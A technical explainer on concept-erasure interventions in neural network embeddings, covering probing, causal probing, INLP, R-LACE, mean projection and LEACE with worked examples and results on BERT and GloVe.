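# Nullifying interventions in neural network representations

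## What a nullifying intervention is and what it is for

A nullifying intervention is an edit to a neural network's internal state that is meant to remove one kind of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers make the edit while the network is processing a text, let it finish from the altered state, and check whether the output has changed. If a language model starts to choose wrong verb forms after grammatical number is removed, they have some evidence that it relied on number to choose them. An older use of these edits, also known as concept removal or concept erasure, is to remove gender, race or another sensitive attribute from representations of text so that software built on those representations cannot use the attribute.

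### Embeddings, layers and probes

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below, and through these steps a token's vector comes to include information from other tokens in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is called its embedding at that layer. After the last layer, a prediction head turns an embedding into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

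In the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", [MASK] hides a word that BERT, a language model built to fill such gaps, has to predict. The singular subject "boy" requires "locks" rather than "lock", even though the plural noun "keys" is closer to the gap. In *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested BERT on subject-verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences, some of them built like this one. BERT gave the correct verb form the higher probability 98.62% of the time. Since its prediction head receives only the embedding at the gap, that embedding must differ systematically between singular and plural subjects.

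A concept, conventionally written Z, is here a property of the input with a set of possible values, such as grammatical number. Researchers usually test whether embeddings encode a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's value from an embedding. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general scheme, in which a model f turns a text x into a representation f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g maps f_l(x) to a value of Z. For the boy and his keys, a researcher would collect the embeddings at the gap from many sentences, label each by whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural, train g on some of them and measure its accuracy on others.

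Canby and colleagues trained one probe to predict the grammatical number of the subject and another to predict that of the noun just before the gap ("keys" in the example). Accuracy was 99.4% for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun. As a baseline, a classifier that ignored the embedding and always answered "singular" would be right for 69.8% of the subjects and 81.5% of the other nouns in their test set.

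### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe can read the number of "keys" from BERT's embedding at the gap, even though English grammar gives that noun no role in choosing the verb and BERT nearly always chooses correctly. A model *uses* a concept if its later computation depends on that information, so that changing the information would change the output. A probe's accuracy cannot establish this, because the probe is a separate classifier that researchers train after the model is finished. Belinkov describes a disconnect between the two, since the probe's score does not depend on what the model later does with the embedding.

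Belinkov reviews two experiments that illustrate this worry. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it from the resulting models. Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels, which a probe can only memorise, and found that nonlinear probes in particular could do well on them. Part of a high score may therefore come from the probe rather than the embedding. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the basic problem as a limit of probing, since an embedding may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses.

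### Editing the embedding and resuming the computation

Causal probing addresses this objection with an experiment. The researcher runs the model on the sentence up to layer l, which produces an embedding h for the gap. They replace h with an edited version ĥ, in which the encoding of the concept is different or missing, and run the remaining layers from l+1 onward with their weights unchanged. They then compare the model's probabilities for the hidden word with those from the unedited run. For a single sentence, this means comparing the probabilities of "locks" and "lock" before and after the edit. Over a test set, it usually means measuring the drop in accuracy.

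*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that probing and causal probing can give very different results. A linear probe on BERT's embeddings was 85.12% accurate at telling whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.25% for a constant guess. When Elazar and colleagues removed that information just before the prediction head, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.00% to 94.21%. So by the standard of causal probing, the last stage of the network does not use the phrase boundaries that the probe detects so well, although they suggest that an earlier stage may.

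The layer at which the researcher intervenes therefore matters. It also matters because, in the lower layers, the embeddings of other tokens, such as "boy", contain the number of the subject too, and later layers can copy it back to the gap through attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. For this reason, Canby and colleagues ran their main tests on the embedding at the gap in BERT's final layer, which is followed only by the prediction head, so no later layer can restore the information that the edit removed.

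A nullifying intervention, written do(Z=0), should leave the embedding with no value of the concept. The other sort of edit, a counterfactual intervention, written do(Z=z'), should replace the value with another, so that the embedding for "the boy with the keys" encodes a plural subject. The "do" comes from the theory of causation, where it marks a variable that someone has set from outside rather than observed. The zero means "no value", not that the numbers in the embedding become zero. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a related technique, zero ablation, which does set numbers to zero: it zeroes the output of a whole network component, regardless of what the component encodes.

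The two edits also differ in how precisely we can predict their effects. If BERT picks its verbs by the number of the subject, a successful do(Z=plural) should make it prefer "lock", and we can count how often it does. After a successful do(Z=0), the model might rate both forms about equally, choose whichever form is more common in text, or choose the form that agrees with "keys". We can confidently predict only that its preference for the correct form should weaken. For some concepts, it is also doubtful whether "no value" is a possible state. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies erasure to medical symptoms, which a patient can lack, but not to gender or occupation, where every change is from one value to another.

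### What deleting a direction does to a vector

Most nullifying methods in use are based on one operation, projection. A linear probe for a concept with two values is a vector, w, with as many numbers as the embedding. To classify an embedding h, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the products, which gives the dot product, h·w. A positive dot product might mean "singular" and a negative one "plural". If w has length 1, the dot product also measures how far h extends in the direction of w.

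Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show what happens. Let w be (0.6, 0.8), and let the embedding at the gap in "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" be (2, 1). The probe computes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and answers "singular". The part of the embedding that lies along w is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the probe computes 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, a tie. As a formula:

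ĥ = h − (h·w)w

If the embedding for "the boys with the keys" is (−0.4, −2.2), the probe computes −2 and predicts "plural". The part along w is (−1.2, −1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6) again. The singular and plural sentences now have the same embedding at the gap, so no classifier could tell them apart from it.

When embeddings have two dimensions, the points that score zero form a straight line through the origin at right angles to w. This line is the null space of the probe and the boundary between its "singular" and "plural" regions. Null-space projection moves every embedding to the nearest point on the line. With d numbers per embedding, the null space has d−1 dimensions, so each deletion removes one dimension. The number of dimensions deleted is the rank of the removal. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) justifies this projection on the grounds that it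 moves each embedding no further than needed to make its score zero.

A counterfactual edit can use the same direction. Subtracting the part along w twice instead of once moves (2, 1) across the boundary to (−0.4, −2.2), which is the embedding of the plural sentence. The nullified embedding is halfway between these two points. *MUtE* (2026) formalizes this connection with a class of erasure functions that each have a corresponding counterfactual mapping. It uses the observation that many concepts in language models appear as a fixed shift from one group of embeddings to another.

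The example is simpler than most real data because its two embeddings differ only along w. If singular and plural subjects also differed, on average, in another direction, deleting w would make this probe fail, but a second probe trained on the edited embeddings could still detect the remaining difference. Ravfogel and colleagues found that this happens often.

### Guarding an attribute and analysing a model

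Whether that second probe matters depends on what the intervention is for. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used an early form of the technique in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* to try to rid word vectors of gender stereotypes, not to study models. They started with a fixed list of 300-number vectors, one per word, that other researchers had derived from Google News articles. They took the differences within ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed one direction that captured most of what the pairs had in common. They then used the subtraction shown above to delete that direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled each result to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition kept their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Schmidt with independently removing several gender dimensions from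 the whole vocabulary.

Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that these methods mostly hid the bias, and that gender was still deeply ingrained in the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues attributed the failure to choosing a few directions by intuition, whereas their own experiments found gender spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. In 2020 they introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from data. INLP trains a classifier, projects the vectors onto its null space, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until no classifier succeeds. Elazar and colleagues then used INLP to analyze BERT.

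Ravfogel and colleagues call their aim guarding. A set of embeddings is guarded for a concept, with respect to a class of classifiers, if no classifier in that class can predict the concept better than by always guessing its most common value. If the class consists of all linear classifiers, the embeddings are linearly guarded. Researchers test an edit by training new classifiers on the edited embeddings. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still uses this test. On a collection of short biographies, for example, it trains one classifier to predict each person's gender, which measures leakage, and another to predict their profession, which measures how useful the embeddings remain.

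In causal analysis, the model is frozen and nothing is trained on the edited embeddings. The test is whether the model's existing weights can still read a value of the concept from them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses such an intervention on texts in which objects are put into boxes and taken out again. A probe detects a signal in the embeddings that marks an object as removed. The experiment projects the relevant token's embedding into the null space of that probe, one layer at a time, and lets the model continue writing. If the model relies on the signal, it should now list the removed object as still in its box.

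Canby and colleagues explain that the definition of success depends on whether the classifier is trained on the nullified embeddings or frozen beforehand. Because 69.8% of subjects are singular, a new classifier trained on perfectly nullified embeddings will learn to always answer "singular" and will be right 69.8% of the time, which is the ideal result for guarding. A frozen classifier has not been trained to fall back on the majority answer, so if an embedding encodes neither singular nor plural, the classifier should give each a probability of one half.

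An edit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the two-number example, deletion sends both sentences to (0.8, −0.6), so the guarding is perfect. But suppose BERT's own weights detect number along a slightly different direction, (1, 0). They classify the two original embeddings correctly, with scores of 2 and −0.4. After the edit, both sentences score 0.8, so the frozen weights classify both subjects as singular. The reverse is also possible. If a new classifier can recover number from a part of the embedding that BERT doesn't use, the edit fails at guarding but may still work for causal analysis. Canby and colleagues similarly object that earlier critics of causal probing showed what a model could learn to recover with further training, but did not establish what an existing model already uses.

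### Four questions for any nullifying intervention

Suppose someone removes from the embedding at the gap the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and BERT begins to confuse "locks" and "lock". Before concluding anything from this about how BERT handles agreement, we need to know whether the concept is gone, whether the rest of the embedding is intact, whether the behaviour changed for the supposed reason, and what the change is being compared with.

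A nullifying intervention should remove the target concept completely and leave everything else intact. If some of the concept remains, a null result is uninformative, because BERT may have used what was left. A positive result is in doubt if the edit also damaged other information, since the prediction head may need that information. Canby and colleagues score the first requirement as completeness and the second as selectivity.

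The supposed reason for a change in the model's behaviour can be wrong even after a fairly clean edit, because concepts can be correlated. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its syntactic function, so deleting one may delete some of the other. To check for this, they give the model the correct labels for the removed concept, retrain the final step, and see whether performance recovers. Improving the edit would not help in a case that Davies and Khakzar describe, where removing either of two concepts changes the output equally and the experiment cannot show which of them explains the behaviour.

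Almost any damage to an embedding lowers accuracy somewhat, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions and required that removing the concept lower accuracy more. It did for parts of speech and syntactic relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the INLP experiment for three of these properties and found that, for two of them, the random deletions lowered accuracy more than the targeted ones.

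## Removing a concept with repeated or adversarial classifiers

INLP repeats null-space projection until newly trained linear probes can no longer predict the concept. A later method, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), searches for a single projection after which no linear probe can predict the concept better than chance. Both methods train classifiers to determine what to remove. Many of their problems arise because the direction that best classifies a concept can differ from the direction whose removal best hides it.

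### The INLP loop

INLP needs a set of embeddings and a label for each, such as the number of the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues define it as a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the embeddings.
2. Project every embedding onto the classifier's null space.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings.
4. If the new classifier beats a constant guess of the most common value, return to step 2 with it. Otherwise stop.

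Each projection is a multiplication by a matrix. For a concept with two values, a round that finds the direction w, of length 1, multiplies each embedding by I − wwᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and wwᵀ extracts the part of the vector that lies along w. After n rounds the matrices combine into one:

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ

The formula is this simple because the directions are at right angles to each other. Gradient descent that starts from zero builds a classifier's weights by adding up multiples of the training embeddings. After the first round, no embedding has a component along w₁, so the second classifier's weights can't have one either. P therefore moves an embedding to the nearest point that lies in all n null spaces, and the order of the rounds makes no difference. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues compute this shared null space from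 the collected directions rather than by multiplying the projection matrices, because rounding errors build up over many multiplications.

Once the loop ends, P is fixed, so a researcher can apply it to embeddings from new sentences without knowing their labels. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that each round shrinks the distance between two embeddings by no more than the difference between their components along w. Two embeddings that the classifier scores equally therefore stay the same distance apart. This limit applies only to a single round, however, and INLP may run for hundreds of rounds.

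### Why the best classifier gives a poor deletion

A small example shows why one round is often not enough. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and half of the subjects are singular and half plural. The singular embeddings have a mean of (1, 0) and the plural ones a mean of (−1, 0). Within each class, both numbers are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so an embedding with a high second number tends to have a high first number too. The covariance matrix within each class is [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

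The classes differ only in the first number, and a classifier that used it alone would be right 84% of the time. The second number has the same distribution in both classes, so it is useless on its own, but it helps in combination because it is correlated with the random variation in the first. The best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. This keeps the average score at 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones but reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6, which raises accuracy to about 95%.

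The weights of this classifier point along (1, −0.8), so INLP deletes that direction. The singular mean's component along it is (0.61, −0.49), and subtracting this leaves (0.39, 0.49). The plural mean moves to (−0.39, −0.49). All the embeddings now lie on the line through these two points. The classes overlap heavily there, but a new classifier still reaches about 68% accuracy. INLP then runs a second round, which deletes the direction of this line and sends every embedding to (0, 0), removing the concept along with all other information in the plane.

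Deleting (1, 0) would have removed the concept in one round. Both class means would have moved to (0, 0), the second number would have stayed the same, and no classifier of any kind could have beaten 50%. INLP missed this direction because the best classifier tilts away from the line between the class means to cancel variation that the two numbers share. The tilt improves classification, but deleting the tilted direction leaves part of the difference between the means in place.

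Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when their covariance with the concept is zero. For a concept with two values, this means that the two classes have the same mean. After the first round of the example, the means are still 1.25 apart, so the embeddings are not yet linearly guarded.

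Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, identify a further problem with the classifier that INLP most often uses, the linear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. When the classes are separable, only the embeddings at their outer edges determine this boundary. Two datasets with the same outline but different interiors can therefore yield the same direction, even though deleting it mixes the classes well in one and badly in the other. The deletion guarantees that no linear classifier will be perfect afterwards, but one error among thousands of embeddings does not come close to guarding the concept. Their method, mean projection, deletes the difference between the class means directly.

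### How many dimensions a round removes

Each round of INLP removes one dimension for a concept with two values. For a concept with k values, a round can remove up to k dimensions, because the classifier has one weight vector for each value. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, from BERT's final layer. Their data has 41 such labels, and INLP deleted 738 directions from the 768-dimensional embeddings in 18 rounds. It deleted 264 directions for twelve coarse parts of speech and 22 for the ends of phrases, a concept with two values.

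These totals are a poor measure of how much of the embedding a concept occupies. By the covariance condition, guarding a concept with k values never requires removing more than k − 1 dimensions, because if all but one of the class means equal the overall mean, the last must equal it too. Forty dimensions would have been enough for the dependency labels. The search removed another 698 unnecessarily, just as it removed two dimensions in the example above when one would have been enough.

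The stopping rule also affects how much INLP removes. Elazar and colleagues stopped once a classifier scored within one percentage point of the majority rate on held-out data. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorization in reasoning tasks, used INLP to remove labels such as the intermediate entity that links two steps of a problem. It stopped when accuracy fell below 10%, which took no more than three rounds. A 10% threshold only suits a concept with many values. Grammatical number has two values in English, so always guessing the more common one is right at least half the time. Ravfogel and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance and call their choice somewhat arbitrary. One of their experiments removed the writer's race from embeddings of tweets. Over the first 180 rounds, accuracy at predicting sentiment barely fell, while the classifier's treatment of the two racial groups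 became much more equal. After that, accuracy fell faster.

### What INLP achieved in 2020

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors with 300 numbers each. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier at first separated the two gendered groups perfectly, as expected, since a single direction had defined the labels. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%.

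They also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones. Ten rounds of INLP brought accuracy down to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions taken from word pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. The comparison may somewhat favor INLP, because its classifier had three classes, so ten rounds could have removed as many as thirty dimensions. Still, the hand-picked directions clearly missed much of the information a classifier could use.

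A second experiment used 393,423 short biographies from the web, labelled with each person's gender and one of 28 professions. The task was to predict the profession without relying on gender. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on BERT's embeddings and then retrained the profession classifier. In each round they trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can remain predictable among nurses, for example, even when it is no longer predictable over the whole dataset. For each profession, they measured the difference between how often the classifier correctly predicted it for men and for women, then took the root mean square of these differences. This gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With a simpler representation based on word counts, 100 rounds narrowed the gap from 0.203 to 0.124, and accuracy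 rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. The two-number example suggests that many deletions may instead be needed because each one removes a slightly wrong direction. Deciding between these explanations required looking for a smaller deletion that worked.

### R-LACE as a game between a projection and a classifier

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, made that search explicit. They set up a minimax game, a problem in which one side tries to lower a quantity and the other tries to raise it:

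min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ·Phₙ)

Here hₙ is the nth embedding, zₙ is its label, and θ holds the weights of a linear classifier. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier's prediction is. P is a projection that deletes k dimensions, and the researcher chooses k beforehand. Training adjusts θ to lower the total loss and P to raise it. INLP optimizes only θ. It finds the best classifier for the current embeddings and deletes the direction given by that classifier's weights. R-LACE instead chooses which dimensions to delete by how badly classifiers perform afterward.

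For linear regression, the game has an exact solution. Let X be the matrix of embeddings, one per row, and y the vector of labels. The best direction to delete is Xᵀy, the covariance between embeddings and labels. After this deletion, no linear regression can do better than always predicting the average label. INLP instead starts by deleting (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the weights of the best regression. In the two-class example, Xᵀy points along (1, 0), and the factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ turns it to (1, −0.8).

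For classification there is no such formula, and gradient methods cannot search the set of projections directly, because a small step away from one projection usually produces a matrix that is not a projection. A projection's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors along its main directions, are all 0 or 1, so it either deletes a direction or leaves it unchanged. R-LACE relaxes the problem by allowing eigenvalues between 0 and 1, as long as their sum stays fixed. During training, P might halve the components along two directions instead of removing one entirely. The average of any two matrices in this larger set, called the Fantope, is also in the set.

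The algorithm alternates between gradient steps that improve the classifier and gradient steps on P that make the classifier worse. After each step on P, it shifts all of P's eigenvalues by the same amount and clips them to the range from 0 to 1, so that they again have the required sum. At the end, it rounds P to a true projection that deletes k dimensions. In a test with k = 6, the eigenvalues had already settled close to 0 or 1, so the rounding changed little.

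Ravfogel and colleagues describe the relaxed game as convex–concave, a type that normally has a single equilibrium. This seems too strong, because for a fixed classifier the standard losses are convex in P, and a method that tries to maximize a convex function can get stuck at a local maximum. They acknowledge that alternating steps may circle the equilibrium without reaching it, and that their own runs did not converge smoothly. To deal with this, every thousand batches they froze P, trained a fresh classifier to convergence and recorded its loss, and at the end they kept the P with the highest loss. In all their experiments, some version of P found during training reduced the classifier's accuracy to the majority rate.

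### One dimension against a hundred

On the GloVe vectors, R-LACE reduced a gender classifier's accuracy from perfect to almost 50% by deleting one dimension. INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20. Haghighatkhah et al. and Dobrzeniecka et al. both say INLP typically needs 10 to 15 rounds. This need not conflict with the GloVe result, because one round with a three-class classifier can remove several dimensions.

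The contrast was sharper for the biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues compressed each BERT embedding to 300 numbers, removed gender with each method and retrained the profession classifier. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time.

| Edit | Dimensions deleted | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
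| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |

INLP first deleted the direction used by a classifier that was over 99% accurate, and the next classifier was only a third of a percentage point less accurate. R-LACE reduced accuracy to chance by deleting a single direction. So not all of the hundred directions that INLP deleted were necessary, at least for preventing linear classifiers from detecting the concept.

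The table also shows that deleting the same number of dimensions can lower accuracy by different amounts. With 100 deleted, INLP lowered accuracy on professions by seven points and R-LACE by less than two. One plausible reason is that INLP's directions all helped to predict gender, and in these biographies gender correlates with profession. The drop also depended on the network. When Ravfogel and colleagues first trained BERT itself to predict professions, deleting 100 dimensions with INLP lowered accuracy only from 85.12% to 84.98%.

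"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" also applies R-LACE to small greyscale photographs of faces, treating the 2,500 pixels as the embedding so that the effect of a deletion is visible. Removing one dimension reduced a classifier's accuracy at detecting glasses to within a percentage point of the majority rate. It did this by adding something like sunglasses to every face. The definition of guarding allows a method to give all the faces the same value for "glasses" in this way, instead of removing the value.

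Removing one dimension may not be best when the goal is to analyse a frozen model. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), another version of their study of BERT and verb agreement, Canby, Davies and colleagues used INLP and R-LACE to remove the subject's grammatical number at every rank from 0 to 40. INLP best balanced completeness and selectivity at rank 8 and R-LACE at rank 33, but even at these ranks, both had low completeness. R-LACE's scores fluctuated at high ranks, so its best rank may be partly due to chance. Still, the results show that a rank chosen to defeat retrained classifiers may not suit a test with frozen ones. Newer methods with exact solutions have since replaced both as the standard for linear guarding. Holstege and colleagues leave INLP and R-LACE out of their comparison because, they say, LEACE and a related method outperform them.

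### Choosing a classifier, a penalty, a rank and a stopping point

Someone who uses INLP must first choose a classifier. If a new classifier is almost as accurate after a deletion as the old one was before it, as in the table, the choice may be a poor one. Comparing the class means before and after the deletion shows whether the classifier's direction missed the difference between them. Testing the result with a different type of linear classifier from the one used in the loop, such as logistic regression after an SVM, also helps because each type gives the embeddings different weights.

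Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also changes the direction. In the two-class example, if the classifier minimises its mean squared error plus 9 times the squared length of its weight vector, the weights point along (1, −0.08), much closer to the difference between the means. This lowers the classifier's accuracy from 95% to about 86% but improves the deletion, after which a new classifier without the penalty reaches only 53% instead of 68%. When one value is more common, too heavy a penalty can make the loop stop too early. If 69.8% of subjects are singular, a classifier with very small weights may predict "singular" every time, and the loop will stop even though the embeddings still encode number. Retraining with a lighter penalty reveals this, because accuracy rises back above the majority rate.

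The stopping rule should use data that the classifiers did not train on. With hundreds of dimensions, a classifier can often fit its training examples by accident, and the loop would keep deleting noise. Too loose a tolerance can also leave part of the concept in place. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, a probe for named entities, such as people and places, was 93.53% accurate against a majority rate of 86.09%, so a tolerance of one point could leave about an eighth of that advantage. The equivalent mistake with R-LACE is to keep the last version of P instead of the best one. It can be detected when a fresh classifier is more accurate after the final P is applied than after an earlier one.

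R-LACE requires the user to choose a rank in advance, and Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest rank that maximises the classifier's loss. In INLP, the number of rounds and the number of values the concept can take determine the rank. If the rank is too low, a new linear classifier can still recover the concept, while too high a rank removes untargeted distinctions. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) found that using INLP to remove the differences between types of verb from BERT's embeddings also removed the difference between verbs and other parts of speech.

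Deleting the same number of random directions helps test whether a drop in performance comes from losing the concept or just from losing that many directions. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove dependency labels from BERT's embeddings of hidden words, it collected 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions available. BERT's accuracy at predicting the words fell from 56.98% to 4.67%. Deleting 820 random directions also lowered it to 4.67%.

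## Removing a concept in one step with mean projection and LEACE

In the example with two normally distributed classes, deleting the direction that joins the class means removes the concept in one step, without the trained classifiers that INLP and R-LACE need. Mean projection applies this deletion to real embeddings. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, collapses the same direction but changes the embeddings less on average. The LEACE paper also proves when linear guarding succeeds.

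### Deleting the difference between the class means

To apply mean projection to grammatical number, a researcher averages the embeddings of singular and plural subjects separately, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference, rescaled to length 1, is w in the formula ĥ = h − (h·w)w. Since the two averages differ only along w, they are equal after the deletion. The method involves no training, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a classifier, penalty or stopping point.

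Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested mean projection by repeating the gender experiments for which Ravfogel and colleagues had designed INLP. On the GloVe word vectors, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at separating masculine from feminine words to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. With neutral words as a third class, two mean projections lowered accuracy to 34.18%, about chance, and INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

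INLP's additional rounds also disturbed the vectors more. For 40 randomly chosen words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours before and after each edit. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and INLP changed 43. For 22 given names, mean projection changed 24 of the 66 neighbours, and INLP changed 56.

INLP scored better on some measures, though. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs with human ratings of similarity, the correlation between these ratings and the similarity of the vectors rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, but only to 0.385 after mean projection. INLP also did better on two of three versions of a test for stereotyped associations. To test whether the later rounds were removing traces of gender that mean projection had missed, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied one mean projection, then deleted 34 random directions, and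 repeated this 500 times. The average correlation with the human ratings was 0.478, close to INLP's figure, and the stereotype scores also moved close to INLP's. Random deletions alone raised the correlation to 0.447, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions and had nothing to do with gender.

Their experiment on biographies is a less direct comparison because they computed a separate mean projection for each of the 28 professions. It therefore compares up to 28 deletions, rather than one, with as many as 300 rounds of INLP. With BERT embeddings, accuracy in predicting professions was 75.2% after the mean projections and 74.7% after INLP, but INLP narrowed the gap between men and women somewhat more.

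### Why equal class means are enough

Haghighatkhah and colleagues chose the means because a mean is one of the most characteristic values of a distribution, and they relied on experiments to show that the choice worked. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that it has to. By their theorem, the following statements are either all true of a set of embeddings or all false:

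- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, whatever convex loss one uses. This is their definition of linear guardedness.
- The mean embedding is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every number in the embedding has zero covariance with every label.

A loss is convex if the average of two predictions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of an SVM are all convex, and linear probes are usually trained with one of them.

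Suppose that singular and plural subjects have the same mean embedding. A linear predictor only multiplies and adds, so its average output over the singular subjects equals its output for their mean embedding. Because the loss is convex, always predicting this average would do at least as well on those subjects. The same holds for the plural subjects, and their average output is the same because the means are equal, so one constant prediction does at least as well as the linear predictor on both groups.

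The proof in the other direction uses cross-entropy. If 69.8% of subjects are singular, the best constant prediction is a probability of 0.698 for "singular". Suppose no linear predictor can improve on it. Then the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero when the weights are zero. This gradient is the average of (0.698 − z)h, where z is 1 for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one. The average of zh is 0.698 times the singular mean, so the gradient is zero only if the singular mean equals the overall mean, in which case the plural mean equals it too.

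The covariance condition is equivalent because the covariance between z and any one number in the embedding is 0.698 times the difference between that number's singular mean and its overall mean. This covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

### The LEACE formula

By the theorem, an edit that replaces an embedding h with Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector, guards the concept exactly when P maps the covariance between embedding and label to zero. For a concept with two values, this covariance points along the difference between the class means, so P must map that direction to zero. Many different edits satisfy this condition, including one that replaces every embedding with zeros.

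From the edits that satisfy the condition, LEACE selects the one with the smallest expected squared distance between the original and the edited embedding. Belrose and colleagues derive it as a formula:

ĥ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

1. Subtract μ, the mean of all the embeddings, and multiply by W, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. This step, whitening, makes the numbers uncorrelated with each other and gives each a variance of 1.
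2. Apply Q, the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened embedding covaries with the label. It extracts the part to remove.
3. Multiply that part by W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtract the result from h.

Step 1 subtracts μ, so the edit leaves the average embedding unchanged. A frozen network has adapted to that average, so shifting it could change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept.

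For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to something easier to interpret. Let δ be the difference between the class means and v the weights of the best least-squares classifier. Then:

ĥ = h − [v·(h − μ) / v·δ] δ

The classifier's score determines how far each embedding moves, and the difference between the means determines the direction. INLP with this classifier would use v for both, while mean projection uses δ.

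### Comparing the size of the edits

LEACE whitens with the covariance matrix of all the embeddings together. In the two-class example, with means of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), this matrix is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], because the distance between the classes adds 1 to the variance of the first number. The direction δ points along (1, 0). The classifier v points along (1, −0.8), as it did for INLP, and its score is x₁ − 0.8x₂. LEACE subtracts this score from the first number and leaves the second alone, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (0.8x₂, x₂).

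| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | (2, 1) becomes | Mean squared change | Distance left between class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂, 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂) | (1.27, 1.59) | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | (0.8, 1) | 1.36 | 0 |

One round of INLP makes the smallest change, but the class means still differ afterward, so it does not erase the concept. LEACE makes the smallest change of the three edits that do erase it. Mean projection replaces the first number with zero, while LEACE replaces it with 0.8x₂, the best linear estimate of the first number from the second, which is unrelated to the concept.

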